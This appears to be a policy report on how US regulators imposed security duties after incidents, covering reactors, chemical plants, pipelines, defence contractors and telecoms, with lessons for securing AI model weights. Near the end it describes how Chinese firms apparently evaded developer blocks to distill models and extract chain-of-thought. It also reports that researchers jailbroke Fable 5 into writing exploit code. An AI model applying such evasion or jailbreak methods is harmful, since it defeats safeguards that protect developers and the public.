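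Instead, the commission told operators to prepare for the damage. Part B.5.b of the February 2002 order required plans to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after a fire or explosion had destroyed a large area of the plant. Operators could use equipment they already had or could easily get. Inspections in 2002 and 2003 found that plants had complied in quite different ways. The NRC wrote more guidance, inspected every plant again in 2005, issued another order in 2006 and put the requirement into the 2009 rule. It had written the 2002 order in five months and operators had begun acting on it, but settling what they had to do took several more years.

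The NRC also leaves defense against enemies of the United States to the government. A 1967 rule, written when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, exempts operators from this duty. Commenters on the 2007 rule asked why al-Qaeda did not count as such an enemy. The commission answered that the 1967 rule was about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

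The nuclear industry wanted the NRC to set a clear limit to its duties, and some critics wanted the NRC to say clearly where the government's duties began, but it refused to draw a line. It said it expected guards to resist any attack, even one beyond the official description of the threat, and that companies and government should plan their responses together. A similar rule for AI developers would quickly raise the same question of where a company's duties end, since foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of model weights.

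### Chemical plants

Chemical plants had no equivalent of the NRC. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated them to prevent accidental releases, and in 2002 it considered extending that power to cover terrorism. It dropped the idea, partly because it expected a legal challenge.

Congress came close to acting on chemical security much earlier than it did. Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill within two months of the attacks, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The industry fought it, especially a provision that would have pushed companies to switch to less dangerous chemicals or processes, and the full Senate never passed it. Meanwhile the American Chemistry Council, the trade association of the large producers, adopted its own security code, which required members to assess their weaknesses, make improvements and have an outsider check them. The code did not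 apply to nonmembers.

In October 2006, five years after the September 11 attacks, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, in a short provision attached to the department's annual funding law. The provision gave DHS six months to write interim rules. The department consulted on a draft over the winter and published the interim final rule on 9 April 2007, about six months after the law passed.

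Under the programme, known as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a site that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it to DHS, which then decided which sites were high-risk. Those sites had to write a security plan that met performance standards for areas such as perimeter security and chemical theft. DHS would approve the plan and inspect the site. Companies could choose their own security measures, because Congress had barred DHS from rejecting a plan for lacking any particular one.

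The department wrote the rule quickly but had trouble running the programme. By late 2011, more than four years after the rule, it had approved no security plans. In 2013 congressional auditors estimated it would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,100 plans in its queue. The programme also depended on companies to identify themselves. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The owner had never reported the site to DHS, though it held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold.

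The department later worked through the backlog, but its authority was never permanent. The 2006 provision was due to expire after three years, and Congress kept renewing the programme, passing a fuller law in 2014. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. DHS could still advise the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites, but it could no longer inspect them or make them follow their security plans.

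## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown and the TSA's security directives

For nearly twenty years after Congress put the TSA in charge of transport security, the agency only advised pipeline companies. A 2007 law explicitly authorised it to regulate them, according to *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, a client note from the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The TSA published voluntary guidelines instead, and did not track which companies followed them.

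The TSA had reasons to issue a binding cybersecurity rule for pipelines before the Colonial attack, but it did not. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* cites a government alert about a Chinese campaign of intrusions into gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013. GAO auditors had already found that the TSA had no process for deciding when to update its guidelines and that its method for assessing risk was out of date. The pipeline programme covered more than 2.7 million miles of pipe but lacked cybersecurity expertise, according to SecurityWeek's *TSA Lacks Cybersecurity Expertise to Manage Pipeline Security Program*. Some critics wanted mandatory standards like those for the power grid.

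### The attack

Colonial Pipeline's 5,500 miles of pipeline carry roughly 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 29 April 2021, an intruder logged in to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff remote access to its systems. The intruder used an employee's username and password on an old VPN profile that did not require a one-time code. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm Colonial hired, told Congress that this login was the earliest sign of the break-in.

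Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the password was complicated. But he confirmed that the old profile had no second login factor, and Dark Reading reported that the company still did not know how the attackers had got in. Deleting the profile, or requiring a code to use it, would probably have closed this route.

On 7 May Colonial found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on its business systems. It came from a Russian criminal group called DarkSide. To protect the systems that monitor and control the pipeline, the company disconnected them, which stopped the flow of fuel. As of 12 May there was no sign that the attackers had reached the control systems, according to GAO, and on 13 May Colonial reported that it was delivering to all its markets again. The shortage therefore came from the company's own precaution, and the criminals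 may not have intended it.

The shutdown lasted six days. Drivers queued at petrol stations along the East Coast, and some people filled bags with fuel (Easterly and Fanning, *The Attack on Colonial Pipeline*, 2023). The resulting emergency declaration covered 17 states and Washington, D.C. (Axios, *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy*, 2023). Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, defended the payment as the right way to end the shortage, though the authorities discourage such payments. The Justice Department had recovered most of the money by 7 June (Tucker and Fox, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*, 2021).

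### The directives of May and July 2021

The TSA announced its first pipeline directive on 27 May 2021, 20 days after the shutdown began (TSA, *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators*, 2021). It took effect at 12:01 a.m. the next day and ran for a year. The directive covered only those oil and gas pipelines and liquefied natural gas plants that the TSA had identified to their owners as critical.

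GOWV (2021), a West Virginia trade association, told its members that these companies had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the cyber defence arm of DHS. They also had to name a coordinator whom the government could reach at any hour. Finally, they had to compare their practices with the TSA's existing recommendations and report the results, including any gaps and their plans to fix them.

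The order's main effect was to get information to the government, which had too little during the attack. CISA's acting director testified that he did not think Colonial would have contacted his agency without the FBI's intervention, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021). David Pekoske, then the TSA's administrator, later said that incident reporting had come "first and foremost" because the government had no consistent framework for it, MeriTalk reported. The order did not require companies to install any particular protection. The TSA could write it quickly because the gap assessment relied on guidelines the agency had already published.

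The TSA followed with technical requirements in July, directing certain operators to put in place specified protections against attack, write a plan for responding to a cyber incident, and review the design of their networks every year. GAO (2021) considered these requirements important because the TSA's voluntary guidelines left out key protections. Most of the July directive was unpublished for security reasons, according to PubKGroup's *TSA, GAO, DOT Officials Testify About Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. Secrecy may have kept attackers from learning what operators had to fix, but it also kept independent engineers from checking whether the rules made sense.

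Opposition to binding rules was weak in the weeks after the shutdown. Jen Easterly, President Biden's nominee to run CISA, told senators that voluntary standards were "probably, not getting the job done". Blount was also open to mandatory standards, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021), though nobody had yet settled what they would contain.

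### Why the TSA could act within three weeks

The TSA issued both directives under an emergency power that Congress gave it after September 11. That power, now in section 114(l)(2) of title 49 of the US Code, lets the agency skip notice and public comment. The law also requires the TSA to consider whether a regulation's costs are excessive, but in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA* (2025), a case about similar orders to railroads, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that this duty does not apply to security directives.

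The Transportation Security Oversight Board, which reviews these directives after the TSA issues them, has more power than it did under the 2001 act. A directive now lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it.

The board ratified both 2021 directives, the July one on 17 August. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), it also consulted the Department of Energy on the May directive, and the department, which has no seat on the board, agreed with the decision. This review is a constraint because the board can end an order, but every member belongs to the executive branch, so neither the companies nor the public have a vote.

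The TSA had held this power for almost twenty years, so the law alone cannot explain why it acted in May 2021. The obvious change was the fuel shortage, which gave voters a direct reason to want action. Earlier intrusions and critical audits had led only to advice, much as no standard addressed the power grid's vulnerability to rifle fire until the Metcalf attack became a public issue. Axios reported in 2023 that experts were still unsure why the Colonial attack had led to so much new policy, but it also noted that the shutdown first brought ransomware to ordinary Americans' attention, which is a likely reason.

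An existing power produced a reporting duty much faster than a new law did. Pipeline companies were under a binding duty to report incidents three weeks after the Colonial shutdown. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but those duties depended on a rule from CISA, due in October 2025. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but had still not finished it in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Most other industries were still waiting for a similar duty five years after the shutdown.

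The number of companies also made a difference. CISA's proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, so CISA has to define who is covered and which incidents count for businesses as different as hospitals and dams. The TSA was dealing with about 100 pipeline operators, so it could notify each one individually and did not have to write a definition that would work for companies it had not identified.

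The Colonial case is the closest precedent for a fast mandate on AI developers. Airports got new rules only a day after the September 11 attacks, but airlines and airports were already used to binding security rules. Pipeline companies, like AI developers now, had been setting their own cyber protections with government advice. There are even fewer frontier developers than pipeline operators, but no agency has as much direct power over their security as the TSA has over pipelines.

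### The backlash and the 2022 rewrite

Operators and some senators objected that the July directive set fixed deadlines, that its rules did not suit industrial control systems, and that the TSA had consulted the companies too little. The complaint about control systems had a practical basis. An office computer can restart overnight to install a security update, but a controller that runs pumps and valves may have to keep working for months. An operator who rushes out an untested update to meet a deadline could cause the kind of stoppage the rule was meant to prevent.

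The complaint about consultation was only partly fair. DHS's inspector general later found that the TSA had considered the industry's comments on both 2021 directives and partly addressed them. But the agency had few people who could judge a technical objection. In July 2021 a GAO official told senators that the TSA had made considerable progress since the earlier audit but still needed more staff. An agency short of experts would naturally turn to the companies that know their own equipment, and an emergency order leaves less time to ask them.

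On 21 July 2022, the TSA reissued the directive, replacing prescriptive measures with what it called performance-based ones, developed with extensive industry input (TSA, 2022). The backlash had forced the agency to make the rules more flexible, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

Under the rewritten directive, the TSA sets the security results operators must achieve, and each operator decides how to achieve them. The operator identifies its critical computer systems and writes a plan to separate its networks, control who can log in, watch for intruders and install security updates. The TSA reviews the plan. An operator that cannot install an update immediately can explain how it will limit the risk in the meantime. DHS had used a similar approach for chemical plants, letting companies choose their own measures.

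The directives were reasonably well matched to the Colonial attack, which exploited a well-known weakness with a well-known fix. If an operator can keep its control systems isolated from its office computers, as the directives require, it has less reason to stop the pipeline when ransomware hits the office, though it may still shut down if it cannot be sure how far an intruder has got. Login controls address the way the attackers came in.

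Flexibility also moved some of the work to the TSA. Judging whether a hundred different plans each achieve the required result takes more time and more knowledge of pipeline engineering than checking whether a company has met a fixed deadline for changing passwords, and the TSA was short of both.

### Checking whether companies complied

A September 2023 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2023) concluded that the 2021 directives should strengthen pipeline companies' defences if the companies carried them out, but that the TSA had not made sure they all did so on time. Several critical operators had missed at least one requirement of the July directive, according to a summary of the audit in the trade publication HSToday.

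The TSA had sent warning notices to operators that fell short and agreed on action plans with them, but it could not easily tell the auditors which requirements were still unmet. It had no standard procedure or formal system for following up, and it did not track the companies' own assessments of whether their protections worked. The inspector general recommended a tracking system, follow-up inspections and a permanent rule, and the TSA agreed to all three.

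This is a more basic failure than the paperwork problem on the power grid, where auditors at least checked the documents. It resembles the early years of the chemical programme, when DHS had published a rule but had not approved any security plans. Companies may have improved their security even if the TSA did not record it, so the audit does not show that the directives were useless. But nobody outside the companies could say with confidence how much safer the pipelines were two years after the order.

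Later audits found other gaps. SC Media's *GAO finds gaps in TSA's cybersecurity efforts* reported that the TSA had wholly or partly carried out only two of six cybersecurity recommendations that the GAO had made over six years. The TSA had completed its strategies for expanding its cyber workforce, but it had still not finished adding cybersecurity to its 14-year-old plan for recovering from a pipeline incident.

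### An emergency renewed every year

The directives expire, so the TSA has kept reissuing them. The July 2023 version required more testing of companies' protections and more reporting on the results. In *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the changes to be fairly modest for operators that had followed the 2022 version. The Transportation Security Oversight Board ratified the 2023 version within a month, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024). The TSA renewed the directive again in 2024, and another version took effect on 3 May 2025, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems.

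By then the emergency order had become an ongoing programme. According to PolicyRisk, the TSA estimates that about 100 operators spend a total of 80,231 hours a year on the directives' paperwork, or roughly 800 hours each. The TSA sought approval to collect the information for three more years, with comments due by 2 February 2026, which suggests that it expected the directives to continue.

The TSA has issued more than twenty emergency cyber directives for pipelines and railroads since 2021. One, first issued for railroads in October 2022, led to the Grand Trunk case, in which two railroad companies argued that an emergency is a sudden event such as a fire or flood, so a threat that has lasted for years does not qualify.

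The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025. It admitted that the argument had "intuitive appeal" but relied on the wording of the law, which lets the TSA act when it decides that an order must issue immediately. The judges noted that the government had kept other national emergencies going for decades, that the TSA updated each directive with new intelligence, and that the board had repeatedly ratified them. Courts traditionally defer to the executive on national security, and the judges saw no reason to do otherwise. But they said that security directives were probably the wrong way to set up elaborate, permanent compliance programmes.

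In August 2022 the TSA proposed cyber requirements for large airports and received hundreds of comments. It withdrew the proposal in November for more discussion, then issued largely the same requirements in March 2023 as an emergency measure, without a formal comment period. Spokane's airport board sued. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit held in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* that the TSA's authority over aviation security covers cyberattacks, although the agency's founding law does not explicitly give it power to regulate cybersecurity.

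Spokane also argued that the oversight board should have ratified the measure. The court did not decide this because nobody had first raised it with the TSA. DHS says in its *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* that the airport measure rests on a separate regulation that does not require ratification. If that is right, the TSA can impose some emergency rules on airports without even the board's review.

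The grid's first cyber standards rewarded companies for listing fewer critical assets. The airport measure avoids this loophole by letting the TSA designate an airport's system as critical even if the operator leaves it off the list. The court accepted the agency's explanation that this prevents gaps.

Courts have not always let the TSA skip public comment. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency over a requirement that airports screen their own workers, according to *Behind Closed Doors No More*, a commentary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. The TSA had invited comments only from airport operators. Because it had used its ordinary power to amend airports' security programmes, it could not rely on an emergency to excuse the lack of public comment.

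The permanent pipeline rule has moved much more slowly than the directives. The TSA asked for early comments in 2022 and expected to publish a proposal in September 2023. At the time of the inspector general's audit, it aimed to publish the final rule by September 2024. It did not publish the proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), until 7 November 2024, after its target date for the final rule.

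| Step | Date | Time after the shutdown began |
|---|---|---|
| May directive announced | 27 May 2021 | 20 days |
| July directive | July 2021 | About 2½ months |
| Directive rewritten around results | 21 July 2022 | 14 months |
| Permanent rule proposed | 7 November 2024 | 3½ years |
| Permanent rule still unfinished | 26 June 2026 | More than 5 years |

The proposed rule would cover 293 operators, of which 115 run pipelines and the rest run railroads, public transport or long-distance buses. Pipeline companies would have to evaluate their cybersecurity every year, carry out a plan approved by the TSA, and have independent assessors test it. They would have 24 hours to report an incident, twice as long as under the original May directive. The TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years for all the industries covered, though companies already bear many of these costs under the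 directives.

Comments on the TSA's proposed permanent rule closed on 5 February 2025. A month later Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the TSA whether the framework was effective, sustainable and balanced against operational needs (Livesay, 2025, *House Homeland Security Chairman Green requests information from TSA on plans for*). In a ruling that August, the Seventh Circuit took the end of the comment period as a sign that a permanent rule was near. The Congressional Research Service found on 26 June 2026 that the TSA had still not finished the rule, and warned that President Trump's order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it further and change its scope.

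## Foreign espionage against defence contractors and telephone networks

The blackout, the September 11 attacks and the Colonial shutdown all harmed people unconnected to the companies involved. Foreign intelligence services seldom cause such harm when they copy files, and weight theft would probably be closer to that kind of case. The US government has long dealt with foreign theft of files from defence contractors and, more recently, with a Chinese intrusion into telephone companies. Chinese AI companies have also copied the abilities of American models through distillation.

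### Defence contractors

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) traces Chinese hacking of US defence contractors back more than twenty years, to a campaign known as Titan Rain. The most famous theft became public in April 2009, when the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35 fighter jet. Former officials told the newspaper that the attacks appeared to come from China. The most sensitive files were on computers with no internet connection, and work on the aircraft continued. The stolen data might have helped a rival air force build a similar jet or fight the F-35, but nobody outside the military could see or measure that loss.

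The Department of Defense put its security rules into its suppliers' contracts because it buys from them and does not license them as the NRC licenses reactors. A clause it finalized in November 2013 required contractors holding certain unclassified technical information to protect it adequately and to report intrusions within 72 hours.

In August 2015 the department replaced the clause's list of protections with NIST 800-171, about 110 security requirements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written for sensitive government information on private networks. The department used an interim rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Contractors protested that they could not comply at once, and by the end of the year the department had given them until 31 December 2017.

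The department mostly relied on the companies' own assurances. By signing the contract, a contractor in effect declared that it met the requirements or had a plan to meet them. False declarations carried some risk. In October 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had broken cybersecurity terms in its defence and NASA contracts. But such enforcement comes after the failure and usually depends on an insider reporting it.

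In January and February 2018, weeks after the deadline, Chinese government hackers broke into the unclassified network of a contractor for a Navy undersea warfare centre. In June, The Washington Post reported that they had taken 614 gigabytes of data from it, including material on a secret project to give submarines a supersonic anti-ship missile. Officials did not name the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had met the 800-171 requirements. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using the protections their contracts required, such as strong passwords and a second login factor.

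To check compliance, the department then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes contractors show that they meet the requirements before they can win a contract. Companies with more sensitive information generally need an outside assessor to confirm this. The first version would have required outside assessments for all contractors. After complaints about the cost to small firms, the department simplified the scheme and let many companies continue to assess themselves.

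| Date | Step | Time since the F-35 report |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Press reports the F-35 theft | |
| November 2013 | Security clause for contracts | 4 years 7 months |
| August 2015 | Contracts adopt NIST 800-171 | 6 years 4 months |
| December 2017 | Deadline for meeting it | 8 years 8 months |
| June 2018 | Press reports the undersea warfare theft | 9 years 2 months |
| January 2020 | First version of CMMC | 10 years 9 months |
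| December 2024 | Rule setting up the CMMC programme takes effect | 15 years 8 months |
| November 2025 | Certification requirements begin to enter contracts | 16 years 7 months |

Certification took more than seven years to reach contracts, even counting only from the 2018 report. Under the department's schedule, the first year relied mostly on self-assessment, with outside assessments beginning in earnest in November 2026 and full application in November 2028.

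Part of the delay came from the size of the Pentagon's supply chain, which has more than 200,000 companies, many of them small workshops. The Pentagon had to build up a body of assessors to inspect them. Even so, it was both the victim of these thefts and the customer with the power to change the contracts, and by 2015 it had decided what protection it wanted. It then took ten years to arrange checks on whether contractors were providing that protection, and no event like the fuel shortage pushed it to move faster.

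These rules bind only companies that want defence work, so the effect of contract terms on AI developers would depend on how much those companies need the government's business.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap law

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. Officials later said the group had breached nine companies and could record calls and locate millions of people. Customers' phones kept working throughout the intrusion. The targets included Donald Trump, then a candidate for president.

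The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these companies, responded much faster than the Pentagon had. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, circulated a draft ruling on 5 December 2024, according to TV Technology's *Incoming FCC Chair Carr Blasts Agency’s Response to Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*. "We do not have the luxury of waiting," she said in a statement quoted by Telecompetitor (2024). The commission adopted the ruling on 15 January 2025, about four months after the intrusion became public and five days before the change of administration.

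The FCC based its ruling on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires carriers to build their networks so that police with a warrant can tap a line. Section 105 of the act also requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "within its switching premises" happens only with lawful authority. The FCC had long treated this mainly as a rule about how carriers handle wiretaps. It now concluded that a carrier must keep out everyone without that authority, including foreign hackers, and must therefore secure its whole network. It said a carrier would be unlikely to comply without steps such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication, and that a carrier that left known flaws unpatched would appear to fall short.

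This looked like an emergency mandate: it took effect immediately, without public comment, and it followed an act of pure espionage. The FCC also proposed ordinary rules that would have required security plans from a wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, but it never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so the comment period never began.

The ruling lasted ten months. Three trade associations petitioned against it in February 2025, and on 20 November the FCC voted 2 to 1 to rescind it and withdraw the proposed rules. The FCC was by then led by Brendan Carr, who had opposed the ruling as a commissioner. It explains its reasons in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

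The legal argument had three parts:

- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules that it has adopted, and it had adopted none on this point. Otherwise enforcement belongs to the courts.
- Section 105 covers interception within a carrier's switching premises, and the ruling had stretched this to every part of the network.
- Interception in federal wiretap law means capturing a communication as it travels. The ruling's password and login measures also protected stored data, which section 105 does not cover.

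The commission also thought the ruling was bad policy because it applied the same duty to every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and did not specify which weaknesses to fix first. Since the attack, carriers had agreed to patch faster, review who can log in, hunt for intruders, and share information with each other and the government, and the FCC preferred to rely on those commitments. It blamed the ruling's faults partly on haste and the lack of public comment.

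The one dissenter, Gomez (2025), argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that section 105 does place a security duty on carriers and that the FCC has the power to implement it. She wrote that cooperation "is not a substitute for obligation" and that the FCC was putting nothing in the ruling's place. She argued that the commission could have fixed any vagueness or poor process by taking comments on a better rule, but the majority declined her proposal for a bipartisan rulemaking to do so. She also worried that calling the ruling unlawful would limit what the FCC could do after the next hack.

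The FCC had the stronger argument about process, and its reading of "switching premises" follows the words of the statute more closely. Its claim that the ruling did not fit the threat is weaker, because the FCC accepts in the same order that Salt Typhoon got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which patching and better logins are meant to fix. The evidence for the voluntary approach is also thin, because it comes largely from the carriers' own letters, which describe steps that "some" providers had taken where practical. USTelecom, CTIA and NCTA's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) called the ruling "prescriptive", while the FCC called it vague, and a broad duty with a few named examples can attract both complaints.

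The commission was willing to impose requirements on companies in other areas. It pointed to new rules that require operators of undersea cables to write and carry out cybersecurity plans, and to others that bar laboratories under hostile foreign control from its equipment testing. Gomez replied that none of these rules would have stopped Salt Typhoon.

The carriers conceded that private companies alone cannot defend themselves against state hackers with unlimited resources. Anthropic takes much the same position when it leaves the most capable state attackers out of its security standard. This is a fair description of the problem, but a company can also use it to resist duties that would stop simpler attacks, such as those Salt Typhoon used.

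### The distillation campaigns

So far, foreign copying of AI models has mainly been through distillation, which doesn't involve stealing the weights. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, and the government then took up the complaint. In July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot AI had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

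The fullest official account is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said that middlemen called "transfer stations" hide where requests come from, teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switches to another route when an AI company blocks one. Some campaigns also tried to extract a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering.

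The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so some of the advisory's dates must be wrong, perhaps only through careless drafting. People also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. According to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, is among those who think it might have helped earlier but is not the main reason for the companies' recent advances. China rejected the accusation as an attack on its AI industry.

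The agencies recommended that American developers detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with each other and with cloud companies. No law required developers to take any of these measures.

No binding duty on developers appears to have followed by early December 2026. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, over distillation that crossed into theft of intellectual property. But in mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that the government had done neither and had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation. A week later, two House members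 introduced a bill to have NIST define distillation attacks and write standards for preventing them. The standards would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Unclear law is one obstacle. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that distillation might or might not break federal laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage. Some legal specialists think it probably falls short of theft, since a model's answers are unlikely to count as intellectual property in the way a book does. Copying weights from a developer's servers would much more clearly be theft. Lohn also found that few laws require AI developers to secure themselves, and that those in California and New York require only incident reports and broadly defined cyber defences.

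Developers meanwhile took their own measures. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, and Anthropic stopped customers from editing conversation history, which had helped them extract its models' reasoning. There are signs that these measures worked. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed its planned date for a new flagship model, which a person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better safeguards.

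That success may not carry over to weight theft. A developer can see distillation in its own account records and loses sales to the imitator, so it can respond and has a reason to. A careful theft of weights might leave no record and produce no visible rival. Lohn pointed out that restricting a model also gives foreign governments more reason to break in, since they cannot try the model as customers.

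### How far the lack of public harm explains the response

Defence contractors slowly got security rules through their contracts, telephone companies quickly got a rule that the next administration withdrew, and AI developers got only advice. The obvious explanation is that the public did not feel the effects of these breaches. Pipelines fit this explanation, since binding orders came only after the fuel shortage.

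Several cases don't fit so well. In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. They used it to spy on federal agencies, and nothing stopped working. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software the same day. It could do so because it already had the power to issue emergency orders to those agencies, just as the TSA and the NRC relied on existing powers. It had no such power over private companies, so private customers received only advice.

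On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November, that Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days, and that the board had reinstated him by 23 November after President Trump lobbied for it.

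In the middle of this, on 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule took effect four days later, three weeks after the first report, and the public could comment only afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of tough oversight by Congress.

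Work on the rule probably began before the scandal. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) called the rule "long-awaited", and the rule's detail suggests months of drafting. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue it. The scandal may have settled that disagreement by making officials look careless about a danger they already knew about, as the Metcalf interviews had done to FERC.

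Congress also moved closer to tighter export controls on 3 December, when the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put three chip export bills into the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The bills had been in preparation for months. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure. No member of the public had lost power or fuel, so a spy story involving a famous man seems able to create some of the pressure for new rules that a visible harm would. A quiet theft of weights would become public as a technical finding, unless it also involved a villain or an embarrassed executive.

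The FCC ruling was so easy to withdraw for reasons other than a lack of public harm, and its legal basis may be one of them. The TSA issued its pipeline directives under an explicit emergency power, and they have survived under both Biden and Trump. The FCC found a network security duty in a wiretap law, and adopted its ruling in the last week of the Biden administration over the objections of its incoming chairman. The chip rule may have a similar weakness, because BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law to cover remote access.

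Espionage fears have also led to lasting rules. Under a law signed in 2020, the FCC keeps a list of communications equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and FCC (2026) proposed further protections against foreign adversaries based on that list. Like the chip rule, the list targets foreign companies' place in American supply chains. Politicians of both parties can support that without penalising an American company that has just been robbed. The security duties placed on the victims either took sixteen years to put in place or lasted ten months.

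A government that suspected China of stealing a model's weights could respond the same way. It could cut the suspected companies off from more chips, which would help somewhat because a stolen model needs computing power to run. But this would not require the developer that lost the weights to protect its next model any better.

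## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In the espionage cases, the government found it easier to restrict foreign companies than the American companies that had lost data. In June 2026, however, it used export controls against an American AI developer. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that night. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. Officials acted because they had heard that users could get round one model's safeguards, not because anything had been stolen.

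### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same weights, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work through the Project Glasswing programme, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it.

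Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

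David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and called the order a misunderstanding.

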